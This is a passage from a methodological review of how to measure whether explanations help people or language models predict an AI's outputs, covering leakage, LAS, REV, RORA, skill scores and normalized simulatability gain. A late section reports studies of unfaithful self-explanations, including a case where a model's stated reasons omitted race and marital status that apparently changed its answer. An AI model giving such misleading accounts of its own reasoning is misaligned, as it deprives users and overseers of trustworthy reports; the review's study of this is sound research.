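Always predicting "no influence" identifies none of the influenced answers, so its G-mean is zero. Guessing by coin toss gets about 50%. In a test with questions about logical entailment, the predictor at first identified only 12% of the influenced answers and wrongly reported influence in fewer than 3% of the others. If hints had also changed 35% of the answers in that test, its ordinary accuracy would have been about 67%, hardly better than the 65% from always predicting "no influence". Its G-mean would have been about 34% whatever share of the answers hints had changed, lower than for coin tossing because it missed most of the influenced answers.

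## Explanations and feedback that give the output away

A participant can score 100% without understanding the AI if something in the test materials reveals its outputs. Researchers call this leakage. It differs from copying the AI's answer from before a question was edited, which assumes that the AI will repeat that answer, because leaked information comes from the output that the participant has to predict. Balancing the item set doesn't help, because leakage reveals the AI's mistakes as well as its right answers.

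### Where leaks come from

The most obvious leak is an explanation that contains the output. In an experiment in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an AI had to choose whether runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to passing out, death or exhaustion. Its explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can predict the answer from that sentence without learning anything about how the AI chose it.

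An explanation can also give the output away through its form. In natural language inference, an AI reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) points out that explanations of the form "A is a B" tend to accompany the verdict that the second sentence follows, while those of the form "A is not a B" tend to accompany the verdict that it contradicts the first. A participant who notices this can predict the verdict from whether the explanation contains "not".

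Numbers in an explanation can also give the output away. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal used listed influential words and their weights, along with the sum of the weights and LIME's estimate of the AI's output. LIME only approximates the AI, so the estimate can be wrong, but a participant who reads that a review has a 93% probability of being positive hardly needs the words to predict the AI's output.

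Feedback can give the output away when the same questions are used again. For example, a participant might predict an AI's answers to 40 yes/no questions, get 60% right and learn after each one whether the prediction was correct. Because there are only two possible answers, this feedback always reveals the AI's answer. If the participant then sees the same 40 questions again, remembers the AI's answer to 20 of them and does no better than before on the rest, they get 20 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 right, or 80%. Accuracy has risen by 20 points, but the participant may be no better at predicting the AI's answer to a new question. With 1,000 possible answers, learning that a prediction was wrong rules out only one, so repeating questions inflates scores less unless the feedback includes the AI's actual answer.

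### Keeping explained items and test items apart

The simplest remedy is to explain some items and test people on others, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward tests. They name three earlier studies that explained the test items themselves, including the 2018 photograph study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

Feedback can be separated from the test in the same way. In the experiments in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, by Chen, Johnson and colleagues, participants answered 15 practice questions, learned after every five which of their answers were correct, and then answered 15 new questions without feedback. Researchers who do this also have to check for near-duplicates between the practice and test questions, because remembering the output for one version of a film review may be enough to predict the output for another.

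In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a chat tool that let people question a text classifier about its decisions. In their prediction study, participants saw an input without the classifier's output, read explanations of that input one after another, and guessed the output whenever they felt ready.

| Explanation | Correct predictions in dialogues that included it |
|---|---|
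| Written justification | 94.7% |
| Most important words | 91.4% |
| Most important sentences | 90.0% |
| Similar examples | 88.5% |
| Edit that changes the output | 85.0% |
| Edit that fools the classifier | 84.0% |

Several of these explanations could give the output away. A sample explanation for a hostile tweet lists three insults as most important "for the hate speech label", which is the output. In the tool's basic version, the written justifications came from a separate language model that was given both the input and the classifier's output. Such a justification could lead every reader to the right prediction without explaining anything about how the classifier works.

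Participants also read about four explanations before guessing, so the percentages don't measure the effect of any single explanation. Six people took part, four of whom had co-written the paper, and each worked through nine inputs. Feldhus and colleagues give no accuracy figure for guesses made without explanations. One of their classifiers was right on 81% of the tweets in its evaluation data and another on 72% of a set of yes/no questions, so a participant who just judged the inputs might have scored well too. The study shows that people can use such a dialogue to work out an output they haven't seen, but not how much of their success came from leakage.

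When the items are separated, an explanation of one input can help with another only if the participant learns something from it that carries over. This design suits a researcher who wants to know whether people have come to understand the AI in general, but it works less well for explanations in ordinary sentences, because many of them concern only the case at hand. For example, an AI comparing a sentence about a girl with one about a boy explained its verdict with "A girl is not a boy". That is a good reason, but it is of little use for predicting the AI's verdict on a sentence about food donations. To evaluate explanations like this, a researcher may have to show each one with its own item and deal with the leakage afterwards.

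### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues proposed a way to do that, called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). It requires three predictions of the AI's output for every item, one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both together. Hase and colleagues used a language model, T5, as the predictor instead of people because it can predict with uniform quality across large datasets. They trained it on the AI's outputs and randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that it learned to predict from either one alone. Without this step, it relied so heavily on explanations that it predicted badly from the input alone, and a weak input-only predictor makes every explanation look more helpful than it is.

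The input-only prediction removes the credit for outputs that anyone could have guessed from the item. For each item i:

gain(i) = correct from input and explanation(i) − correct from input alone(i)

Each "correct" is 1 or 0, so the gain is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference.

The explanation-only prediction sorts the items. If the predictor can name the output from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking, and otherwise as non-leaking. The final score gives the two groups equal weight:

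LAS(leaking) = sum of gains on leaking items ÷ number of leaking items

LAS(non-leaking) = sum of gains on non-leaking items ÷ number of non-leaking items

LAS = (LAS(leaking) + LAS(non-leaking)) ÷ 2

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| | Items | Correct from input alone | Correct from input and explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 76 | +25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 9 | −5 points |
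| All | 100 | 66 | 85 | +19 points |

The raw gain is 19 points, and LAS is (25 − 5) ÷ 2 = 10 points. The raw gain doesn't show that the explanations slightly lowered accuracy when they didn't give the answer away.

The leaking group is usually the larger one, even when people write the explanations. Using T5, Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations leaked in CoS-E, a collection for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and about 97% in e-SNLI, a collection for natural language inference. They do not regard leaking as a defect. A good reason for an answer tends to point to that answer, and "A girl is not a boy" leaks because it is a complete reason. They wanted to measure what else an explanation contributes.

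### What the adjustment changed

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of AIs built in four ways. In two, a single model learned both to answer and to explain. In the other two, a separate model wrote the explanations and the answering model read them. Within each pair, one AI wrote its explanation before an answer was available, and the other wrote its explanation to support a given answer. The table shows T5's accuracy when given the input and the explanation, and LAS with its 95% margin of error, both on a 100-point scale. In the first row, T5 had to predict the answer that the person was explaining.

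| Source of explanations | Everyday knowledge: accuracy | Everyday knowledge: LAS | Inference: accuracy | Inference: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 98.4 | 4.3 ± 2.0 |
| One model, explains first | 81.1 | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 93.7 | −15.8 ± 1.8 |
| One model, supports its answer | 92.3 | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 99.97 | 4.3 ± 4.1 |
| Separate models, explains first | 82.2 | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 93.9 | 0.6 ± 0.9 |
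| Separate models, explains each possible answer | 88.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 99.8 | 6.7 ± 4.5 |

On the everyday questions, the adjustment reversed the ranking between human explanations and those from the single model that supported its own answer. T5 predicted 92.3% of outputs from the model's explanations, more than from the human ones, but the model's LAS was about zero, compared with 14.7 for people. The AI that wrote an explanation for each possible answer came closest to the human score, and Hase and colleagues describe the two as roughly level.

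They also tried training the AIs to produce explanations that helped T5 without leaking. For the single model that supported its answer, this reduced leakage on the everyday questions from 85.6% to 75.2%. LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, but that difference could be due to chance. With the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

### Checking the automated predictor against people

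LAS measures what an observer, here T5, can predict, so its value for human understanding depends on whether T5 resembles a human observer. Three authors tested this by taking T5's place on 600 items. For each item, one person saw only the input, another only the explanation and a third both, for a total of 1,800 predictions.

The annotators and T5 agreed on whether an explanation leaked the output for 468 of the 600 items, or 78%. Most disagreements were leaks that T5 missed. The annotators could name the output from the explanation alone on 428 items, and T5 failed on 87 of those.

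T5 and the people agreed much less on the gains. Of the 159 items where an explanation helped T5, it helped the people on only 50. It usually failed to help them on the rest because they could already predict the output from the input. Of the 85 items where it misled T5, it misled the people on 23. T5 and the people had the same gain on 351 items, or 58.5%, while a rule that assigned every item a gain of 0 would have matched the people on 438, or 73%. The sample partly explains this, since Hase and colleagues deliberately included many items on which T5's prediction changed. They report rank correlations (where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship) of 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for the gain. Both are too strong to be due to chance, but 0.29 is a weak basis for treating T5's gain on any single item as a person's.

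The comparison was also uneven because T5 had trained on the AI's outputs and the annotators had no practice. People were better at predicting human answers and T5 at predicting AI answers, by 12.8 points on average. An AI's explanation may therefore be more informative to another language model than to a person.

Asking people to rate explanations doesn't avoid leakage. Crowd workers in the same study rated explanations from 1 to 5, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could name the output from the explanation alone. LAS was not closely related to the ratings.

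### Where the adjustment fails

Equal weighting gives a few items a lot of influence when most explanations leak. If 97% of the explanations in a test of 9,824 items leak, the 295 or so non-leaking items count for as much as the other 9,529, so each has about 32 times the weight of a leaking one. This makes LAS more uncertain. On one set of inference items, the single model that supported its answer had an LAS of 2.7, plus or minus 8.6 points. If every explanation leaks, there are no non-leaking items to average, and LAS is undefined.

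Even these margins are too narrow, because they don't include the effect of retraining the predictor. Hase and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with three random starting points and got LAS scores of 4.3, 1.7 and 5.3 for the same human explanations on inference. Replacing T5 with another language model, RoBERTa, lowered the score to −1.1. Sia and colleagues object to such measures because the same AI and explanations can receive different scores depending on the predictor. The objection also applies to human participants, whose scores depend on what they know, though people don't usually treat those scores as a fixed property of the explanation.

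Sorting explanations into leaking and non-leaking is crude. With two possible outputs, a predictor that reads an irrelevant explanation will still guess correctly about half the time, and each lucky guess counts as a leak. Hase and colleagues checked whether this two-way split affected LAS by using T5's probabilities to sort the items into as many as 100 groups by degree of leakage. LAS typically changed by less than one point, so in their data the small size of the non-leaking group was a bigger problem than the two-way split.

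The most serious weakness of LAS is that it limits the reward for merely restating the output but doesn't remove it. Within the leaking group, "The answer is exhaustion" gets a gain of 1 whenever the predictor would have failed without it. Suppose someone replaces 95 of the 100 explanations in the example with the bare answer and the other five with nonsense. From the inputs alone, the predictor gets 62 of the 95 and 4 of the 5 right, or 66 in total, as before. With the new explanations, it gets all 95 and still 4 of the 5, so the gains are 34.7 points and 0. LAS is (34.7 + 0) ÷ 2 = 17.4, well above the 10 that the genuine explanations scored.

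### Measuring what goes beyond a restatement

Later measures try to give a restatement no credit at all. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, build the restatement themselves and measure what the explanation adds to it. From the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer "refrigerator", a program creates the sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One predictor reads only this sentence, and another reads it along with the explanation. The score compares the probabilities they give to the answer:

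REV = log p(answer | restatement and explanation) − log p(answer | restatement)

If the restatement alone gives the answer a probability of 60% and the explanation raises it to 90%, REV is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 0.41. An explanation that adds nothing scores 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0. Using probabilities also avoids having to sort explanations into leaking and non-leaking.

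There is an obvious difficulty, which is that the restatement contains the answer. If the first predictor is already 99% sure, the best possible explanation can add only 0.01. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, raise this objection and propose to make the predictor ignore the leaking words instead. Their method first trains a very small model to name the answer from the explanation alone. Such a model is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it depends on are probably giveaways. A larger model then rewrites those words to suit each of the possible answers, while the rest of the explanation mostly stays as it was. Finally, a predictor trains on the original and the rewritten explanations together, with a penalty if it relies on anything that works in one version but not in the others. The score is the average of:

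log p(answer | question and explanation) − log p(answer | question)

The first probability comes from the predictor trained to ignore giveaways, and the second from one that never sees an explanation.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on explanations whose ranking is hardly in dispute. Human explanations should score well, adding "The answer is True" to them should not change their scores, and a bare answer or a restated question should score near zero. The first three columns of numbers are for StrategyQA, the yes/no questions used in earlier studies, and the last three are for ECQA, a set of human explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The measures have different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

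| Explanation | Yes/no: LAS | Yes/no: REV | Yes/no: RORA | Multiple choice: LAS | Multiple choice: REV | Multiple choice: RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.365 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| Human plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.373 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.425 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| Answer only | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.506 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

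On the multiple-choice questions, LAS ranks the bare answer highest and the human explanation lowest. REV ranks them correctly there, but on the yes/no questions it scores a bare answer above a human explanation. RORA ranks them correctly on both. When Jiang and colleagues removed RORA's steps for handling giveaways, the bare answer scored 0.673 on the yes/no questions, almost the 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) that a predictor gains by going from a coin toss to certainty.

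RORA doesn't remove all leakage. On multiple choice, explanations that only restated the question and answer still scored 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for the human explanations in CoS-E. However, the version of CoS-E tested is known for its poor quality. The results also depend on settings. If the penalty is too strong, the predictor stops using useful content as well as the giveaways, and all scores fall towards zero.

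Jiang and colleagues compared RORA with human judgement on 229 yes/no questions, each with explanations by four language models. Annotators judged whether an explanation supported the answer and how much it added beyond repeating it. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators, with GPT-4 first. For individual explanations, RORA's scores correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV.

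REV and RORA measure how well an explanation supports a given answer. They have a limitation for output-prediction tests that LAS doesn't, because their experiments trained the predictors on the correct answers, while the LAS experiments trained T5 on the AI's actual outputs. An AI that answers wrongly but gives a good argument for the right answer to each question could get a high RORA score and mislead everyone who tried to predict its answers. A researcher could train the REV and RORA predictors on the AI's outputs instead, but the existing validation results might not apply.

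Sia and colleagues test the AI on a sentence built from its explanation, so there is no predictor to whom the explanation could leak the output. Suppose an AI labels "The dog is barking at the girl" as following from a description, and its explanation is that the dog is an animal. Their method replaces "dog" with "animal" and checks whether the AI also labels "The animal is barking at the girl" as following. If it doesn't, the explanation doesn't match the AI's behaviour. The method requires explanations with a simple logical form. A naive substitution using "The boy is outside" and the explanation that tire swings are usually installed outside produces the claim that the boy is a tire swing.

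### Testing the materials before the study

All of these measures apply to explanations that already exist in large numbers. A researcher who is about to recruit participants has to find out what the planned screens reveal about the AI's output. For this, Chen, Johnson and colleagues propose SimEvals, which train an algorithm on exactly the information that participants would see and then test it on new items. If the algorithm can't predict the AI's output from that information, people probably can't either, and the researcher can drop that explanation before paying anyone.

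They tried this on the income records from Hase and Bansal's study:

| Materials | Algorithm, 16 training examples | Algorithm, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Anchor | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |

The order is the same in each column, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues conclude that the method can identify promising explanations. But the algorithm received the explanation of the item it had to predict, whereas Hase and Bansal's students saw explanations only of other items or, in counterfactual tests, of the original input. The human figures also combine forward and counterfactual tests, while the algorithm did only the forward one. With LIME, the algorithm reached 99.8% after 32 examples, as one would expect if it had learned to read the output off the explanation. Such a result can therefore mean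 either that an explanation is promising or that it gives the output away.

Training the algorithm on the explanation alone helps to tell these apart, as in LAS. If it does nearly as well without the input, the researcher should check what the explanation contains, remove any displayed output or probability, and run the trial again. An algorithm that sees only the input is also useful, because its 82.3% after 16 examples shows how much of the AI's behaviour on those records was predictable without explanations.

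In a second experiment, people did much worse than the algorithm at predicting whether an AI's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. Each question involved a different AI, so the algorithm couldn't succeed by memorising one AI's behaviour. With LIME, the algorithm scored 99.7% after 1,000 examples, while 20 people averaged 69.4%, some of them having learned to use the explanation and others not. With SHAP, another method that gives each feature an importance score, the algorithm scored 64.9% and people scored 41.4% (±6.1 points), which is below the 50% expected from guessing. A positive SHAP score doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, but some participants may have read it that way. An algorithm trained on the right answers can learn to disregard a misleading number, so its accuracy doesn't show whether an explanation will mislead people.

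Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore treat the algorithm's accuracy as a measure of the information available, not as a forecast of human scores, and advise against relying on small differences. A low score for the algorithm also does not prove that the materials are free of leaks. T5 missed a fifth of the leaks that three human readers found, so a researcher should also give a few people the explanations without the inputs and see how many outputs they can name.

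## Reporting the gain over simple strategies

Balanced items and leak-free materials weaken simple strategies but rarely reduce all of them to chance. To interpret a score, readers still need to know what each strategy would have scored on the same items, how much better the participants did, and whether luck could explain the difference.

### Differences and skill scores

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

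gain = A − B

Here A is the participants' accuracy and B is the baseline.

B can also be the score in a comparison condition. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training two models to predict the outputs of the AI under test, one with explanations and one without. Both models have the same design as that AI. The gain is the difference between their accuracies. The model trained with explanations also receives an explanation for each new item, so an explanation that reveals the output would raise the gain.

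The comparison condition determines what the gain measures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave some participants feedback during practice and also showed them either how confident Vicki was in its top five answers or a map of the image regions it relied on. The researchers compared them with people who received only feedback, and found that the extra information brought no statistically significant improvement. If the comparison group had received no feedback, the researchers might have attributed to the maps an improvement that came from the feedback.

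*I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) found, in a study with 100 people, that choosing example images to suit each person's knowledge helped people predict a classifier's outputs better than a rival method of choosing examples did. The tailored examples may have helped by teaching people to classify the images themselves, rather than by teaching them about this classifier in particular. In one experiment with simulated users, for example, the user could not tell apart two species of auklet, a seabird. A person who learned to tell them apart would get better at predicting any accurate bird classifier.

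Reporting the gain as a plain difference works well when the scores being compared share a baseline. In an experiment in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a language model predicted an AI's answers after reading the sentences from a passage that had most influenced an earlier answer. On average, exact matches rose by 13.8 points with one sentence and 16.9 with three. Both gains are measured from the same score without explanations, so the two extra sentences added about 3 points.

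When baselines differ, equal gains can mean different things. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The skill score takes this into account by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

skill score = (A − B) ÷ (1 − B)

A perfect participant scores 1, and one who only equals the baseline scores 0. For the participant who got 75 of the 100 questions right:

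| Baseline | Baseline score | Gain | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% | +25 points | +0.50 |
| Always saying yes | 70% | +5 points | +0.17 |
| Always giving the true answer | 78% | −3 points | −0.14 |

The scale is asymmetric around zero. Someone who gets every prediction wrong scores −1 against the coin-flip baseline but about −3.5 against the true-answers baseline, so a score of −0.14 isn't the mirror image of +0.14.

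Untrained participants correctly predicted 21.27% of Vicki's exact answers. Always guessing Vicki's most common answer overall would score 13.4%, so their skill score against that baseline is (21.27 − 13.4) ÷ (100 − 13.4) = +0.09. Guessing its most common answer to each question would score 31.43%, which makes their skill score (21.27 − 31.43) ÷ (100 − 31.43) = −0.15. The same predictions are therefore slightly better than the first baseline and worse than the second. Participants who received feedback did better than both baselines, with skill scores of +0.44 and +0.29.

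A trained program can also serve as a baseline. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 81,000 examples to predict Vicki's successes and failures from the question and the photograph alone. It was right 65% of the time. People with feedback were right 75.75% of the time, which gives them a skill score of +0.42 against always guessing success and +0.31 against the network. The network could learn which kinds of question Vicki tends to get wrong, so it partly makes up for the missing question-by-question baseline in failure prediction, but only partly, because they trained it on a wide range of questions and not specifically on the seven in the test.

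### Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Some statistics correct for common outputs without requiring the researcher to name a strategy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the participant's accuracy on each of the AI's outputs:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy where the AI says yes + accuracy where it says no) ÷ 2

Always predicting yes matches all of the AI's yeses and none of its noes, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Predicting the true answer matches 54 of the 70 yeses and 24 of the 30 noes, so its balanced accuracy is 78.6%. Balanced accuracy therefore removes the advantage of always predicting the majority answer, but not the advantage of predicting the correct one.

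Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

This is a skill score with an unusual baseline, the expected agreement, which is what the participant would score by assigning the same number of yes and no predictions to questions at random.

Someone who always says yes agrees with the AI on 70% of questions. Reshuffling their 100 yeses changes nothing, so the expected agreement is also 70% and kappa is 0. Someone who gives the true answers says yes 60 times and no 40 times, while the AI says yes 70 times and no 30 times. Their expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Their observed agreement is 0.78, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.52.

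This person may know nothing about the AI, even though many researchers would call a kappa of 0.52 moderate agreement. Kappa corrects for how often each label occurs, but not for the agreement that comes from the participant and the AI both trying to answer the same questions.

The two people who scored 75 are an extreme example of this limitation. The woman gave her own answers and got three questions wrong that the AI got right. Suppose the AI answered yes to two of those three. The man, who had studied the AI, matched 59 of its right answers and 16 of its wrong ones. Suppose 41 of those right answers and 11 of the wrong ones were yes.

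| | AI's yeses matched | AI's noes matched | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| Always the true answer | 54 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 78% | 78.6% | 0.52 |
| The woman who answers for herself | 52 of 70 | 23 of 30 | 75% | 75.5% | 0.46 |
| The man who has studied the AI | 52 of 70 | 23 of 30 | 75% | 75.5% | 0.46 |

No formula that uses only the predicted and actual outputs can tell these two people apart, because their counts are identical. The researcher has to score the AI's errors separately to distinguish them.

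People's predictions can also have a positive kappa but a negative skill score. In the first failure-prediction test with Vicki, kappa is about +0.09, but the skill score against always guessing success is −0.04.

### Could luck explain the lead?

A participant and a simple strategy make the same prediction on many items. Only the items where their predictions differ can show which of them is better.

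The man in the table differs from the majority strategy of always saying yes only on the 41 questions where he says no. He is right on 23 of them and wrong on 18, which gives him his 5-point lead. If he were no better than the strategy, each of those answers would be like a coin toss, and he would get at least 23 right about 27% of the time, so his lead is weak evidence that he is better. Someone who said no only five times and was right every time would also lead by 5 points, but luck would produce that result only 3% of the time.

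The man is 3 points behind the correct-answer strategy, so his total provides no evidence that he understands the AI. His predictions on the 22 items the AI got wrong are more informative. He matched 16 of the AI's answers, while the correct-answer strategy would match none and a coin-tosser would match 16 or more about 3% of the time. A participant who makes the same mistakes as the AI could also do well on these items.

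If there are several simple strategies, participants should be compared with the one that scores highest on the test items. It is best to list the strategies beforehand and to work out the model's most common answers from other items, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did with Vicki's. A researcher who tries many strategies on the test items will eventually find one that does well by luck, which will make participants look worse at predicting than they are.

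A short test gives only a rough estimate of one person's accuracy. Hase and Bansal's participants predicted 16 or 32 outputs in each round. Suppose someone gets 20 of 32 balanced items right, or 62.5%. Their underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 77%. Someone guessing at random would have about an 11% chance of scoring at least that high, so about three people in a group of 30 guessers would do so.

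To reach the usual 5% threshold, the person needs 22 correct predictions. Someone whose real accuracy is 62.5% will get that many only about three times in ten, so the test would usually fail to detect their skill. It would need about 100 items to detect that skill four times in five.

Averaging over many participants reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of participants, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If 40 participants all answer the same 32 questions, a few unusual questions can raise or lower everyone's score. Hase and Bansal accounted for this by resampling both participants and questions, and a comparison with a simple strategy needs the same resampling.

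### A normalized gain for self-explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied the skill score to self-explanations, which are a language model's accounts of why it gave an answer. Earlier researchers often planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned using it. Newer models rarely follow such hints, and Anthropic stopped using this test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mayne and colleagues wanted a measure that would still work once models stopped making that kind of mistake.

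Eighteen language models from five families chose between two answers to questions based on seven datasets. The questions included whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, and whether a person earned more than $50,000. One dataset consisted of self-driving car dilemmas in which the model chose who would die.

The researchers made 7,000 pairs of similar questions, 1,000 per dataset. In the six datasets of records, both questions came from existing entries that differed in at most two features. This avoided the unrealistic combinations that can arise when a program edits one feature at a time, such as an executive on a very low salary. For the dilemmas, they paired scenes that had the same types of character in different numbers.

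Five other language models, or in some cases the tested model itself, acted as predictors. A predictor saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question, and predicted the answer to the second question. It made one prediction without the explanation of the first answer and one with it. The researchers then calculated the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

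*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) has since used the same measure with multiple-choice questions.

For GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 34.7%. Errors fell from 275 to about 180 per 1,000 predictions. This is a net drop, so the explanations might have corrected 95 predictions and introduced no new errors, or corrected 150 and introduced 55 new errors.

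| AI under test | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 3.78 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37% | 81.19% | 10.82 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50% | 82.05% | 9.55 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 7.38 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.63% | 82.44% | 7.81 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62% | 79.68% | 8.06 | 28.4% |

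All 18 gains were positive and statistically significant. The first two rows contain the lowest and highest NSG. Normalizing can change the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised accuracy by more points than Gemini 3 Flash's, but Flash has the higher NSG because its predictors had fewer errors left to correct.

Some results were well below these averages. NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, which means the predictors made 30% more errors after reading the explanations.

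Mayne and colleagues also counted explanations after which all five predictors were wrong. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. It gave the opposite answer for an otherwise identical Black, divorced woman, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. The researchers call such explanations egregiously unfaithful or highly misleading. The count has no baseline, so it includes pairs that all five predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation, and in those cases the explanation did not mislead them.

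No people made predictions in this study. In Hong and Roth's study, volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they read GPT-4's explanations, an NSG of only about 5%. The two studies used different questions, so this doesn't prove that people benefit less than language models, but it is a reason not to assume that they benefit as much.

### What the predictors knew without an explanation

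Mayne and colleagues' main baseline is the predictors' accuracy when they see the first question and its answer but no explanation. This is a sensible baseline for measuring what an explanation adds, because a user who reads an explanation has normally seen the answer too.

In a further test, the researchers also hid the first question and answer, so the predictor saw only the second question. It could do little more than answer that question itself and assume the tested model would agree. The test covered the six Qwen 3 models and three predictors, and explanations again produced a significant gain for every model.

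The gain over this baseline was largest for Qwen 3 0.6B, the model with the smallest gain in the main results. This model almost always chose the same option throughout a dataset, regardless of what the record contained. Predictors could not have guessed that from the second question alone, but a single earlier answer was a strong clue. Much of the gain therefore came from learning a base rate from the answer, not from the explanation.

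The correct-answer strategy, which always predicts the true answer, would have done badly in this study. On the six datasets that have right answers, it would have scored about 67% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Gemma 3 1B, because that is how often each model answered correctly. The score for Gemma 3 1B is worse than tossing a coin. The predictors may still have shared some of the tested models' mistakes. The test without the first answer measures this only for the Qwen 3 models.

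### Would copying have done better?

The copying strategy is the obvious comparison, because each predictor could see the first answer and the two questions were nearly the same. Mayne and colleagues don't report its score. They balanced the records by the right answer, which doesn't determine how often the tested models kept their answers.

What they do report is that predictors expected too many changes. On pairs where the tested model gave the same answer twice, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations reduced this error for all five:

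| Predictor | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Wrongly predicted a change, without | Wrongly predicted a change, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

A predictor that copied the first answer would never make this mistake, and its score would equal s, the share of pairs on which the answer stayed the same.

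The table limits s, the share of unchanged pairs, but doesn't determine it. Qwen3-32B was wrong on 35% of all pairs and 38.8% of the unchanged ones. The errors on unchanged pairs can't exceed the total, so 0.388 × s is at most 0.35 and s is at most about 90%. The published figures are compatible with an s of 85%, at which copying would beat every predictor in the table, even those with explanations, and with an s of 55%, at which it would lose to all of them.

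The same unknown number affects what the gains mean. The overall gain combines the improvement on unchanged pairs with the improvement on changed ones:

gain = s × (improvement on unchanged pairs) + (1 − s) × (improvement on changed pairs)

For Qwen3-32B, the overall gain was 11.9 points, and the improvement on unchanged pairs was 38.8 − 20.4 = 18.4 points. If half of the answers stayed the same, unchanged pairs account for 9.2 points of the gain, and accuracy on changed pairs must have risen by about 5 points. If 80% stayed the same, unchanged pairs account for 14.7 points, which is more than the total gain, so accuracy on changed pairs must have fallen by about 14 points.

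The turning point for Qwen3-32B is at about 65%. Above that, the explanations would have made the model worse at spotting real changes, and its entire gain would have come from predicting "no change" more often. The turning points for gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 mini are between about 63% and 73%, while Gemini 3 Flash's is close to 89%.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the drop in false alarms as a benefit, because explanations "actively correct predictor errors". Explanations do correct errors, but one could do so even if it contained nothing accurate about how the AI decides. It gives reasons for the AI's first answer, and a predictor that has just read several paragraphs in favour of "no heart disease" may become less willing to predict a different answer. Telling the predictor in one sentence that small differences seldom change this AI's answers might have a similar effect.

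For at least one model, copying was probably a strong strategy. If Qwen 3 0.6B chose its favourite option for 90% of the questions in each dataset, at most 20% of its answers could differ within a pair, and copying would score at least 80%. The five predictors averaged 69.51% even with explanations. (The 90% is only an illustration, since the study describes the model's habit without giving a percentage.)

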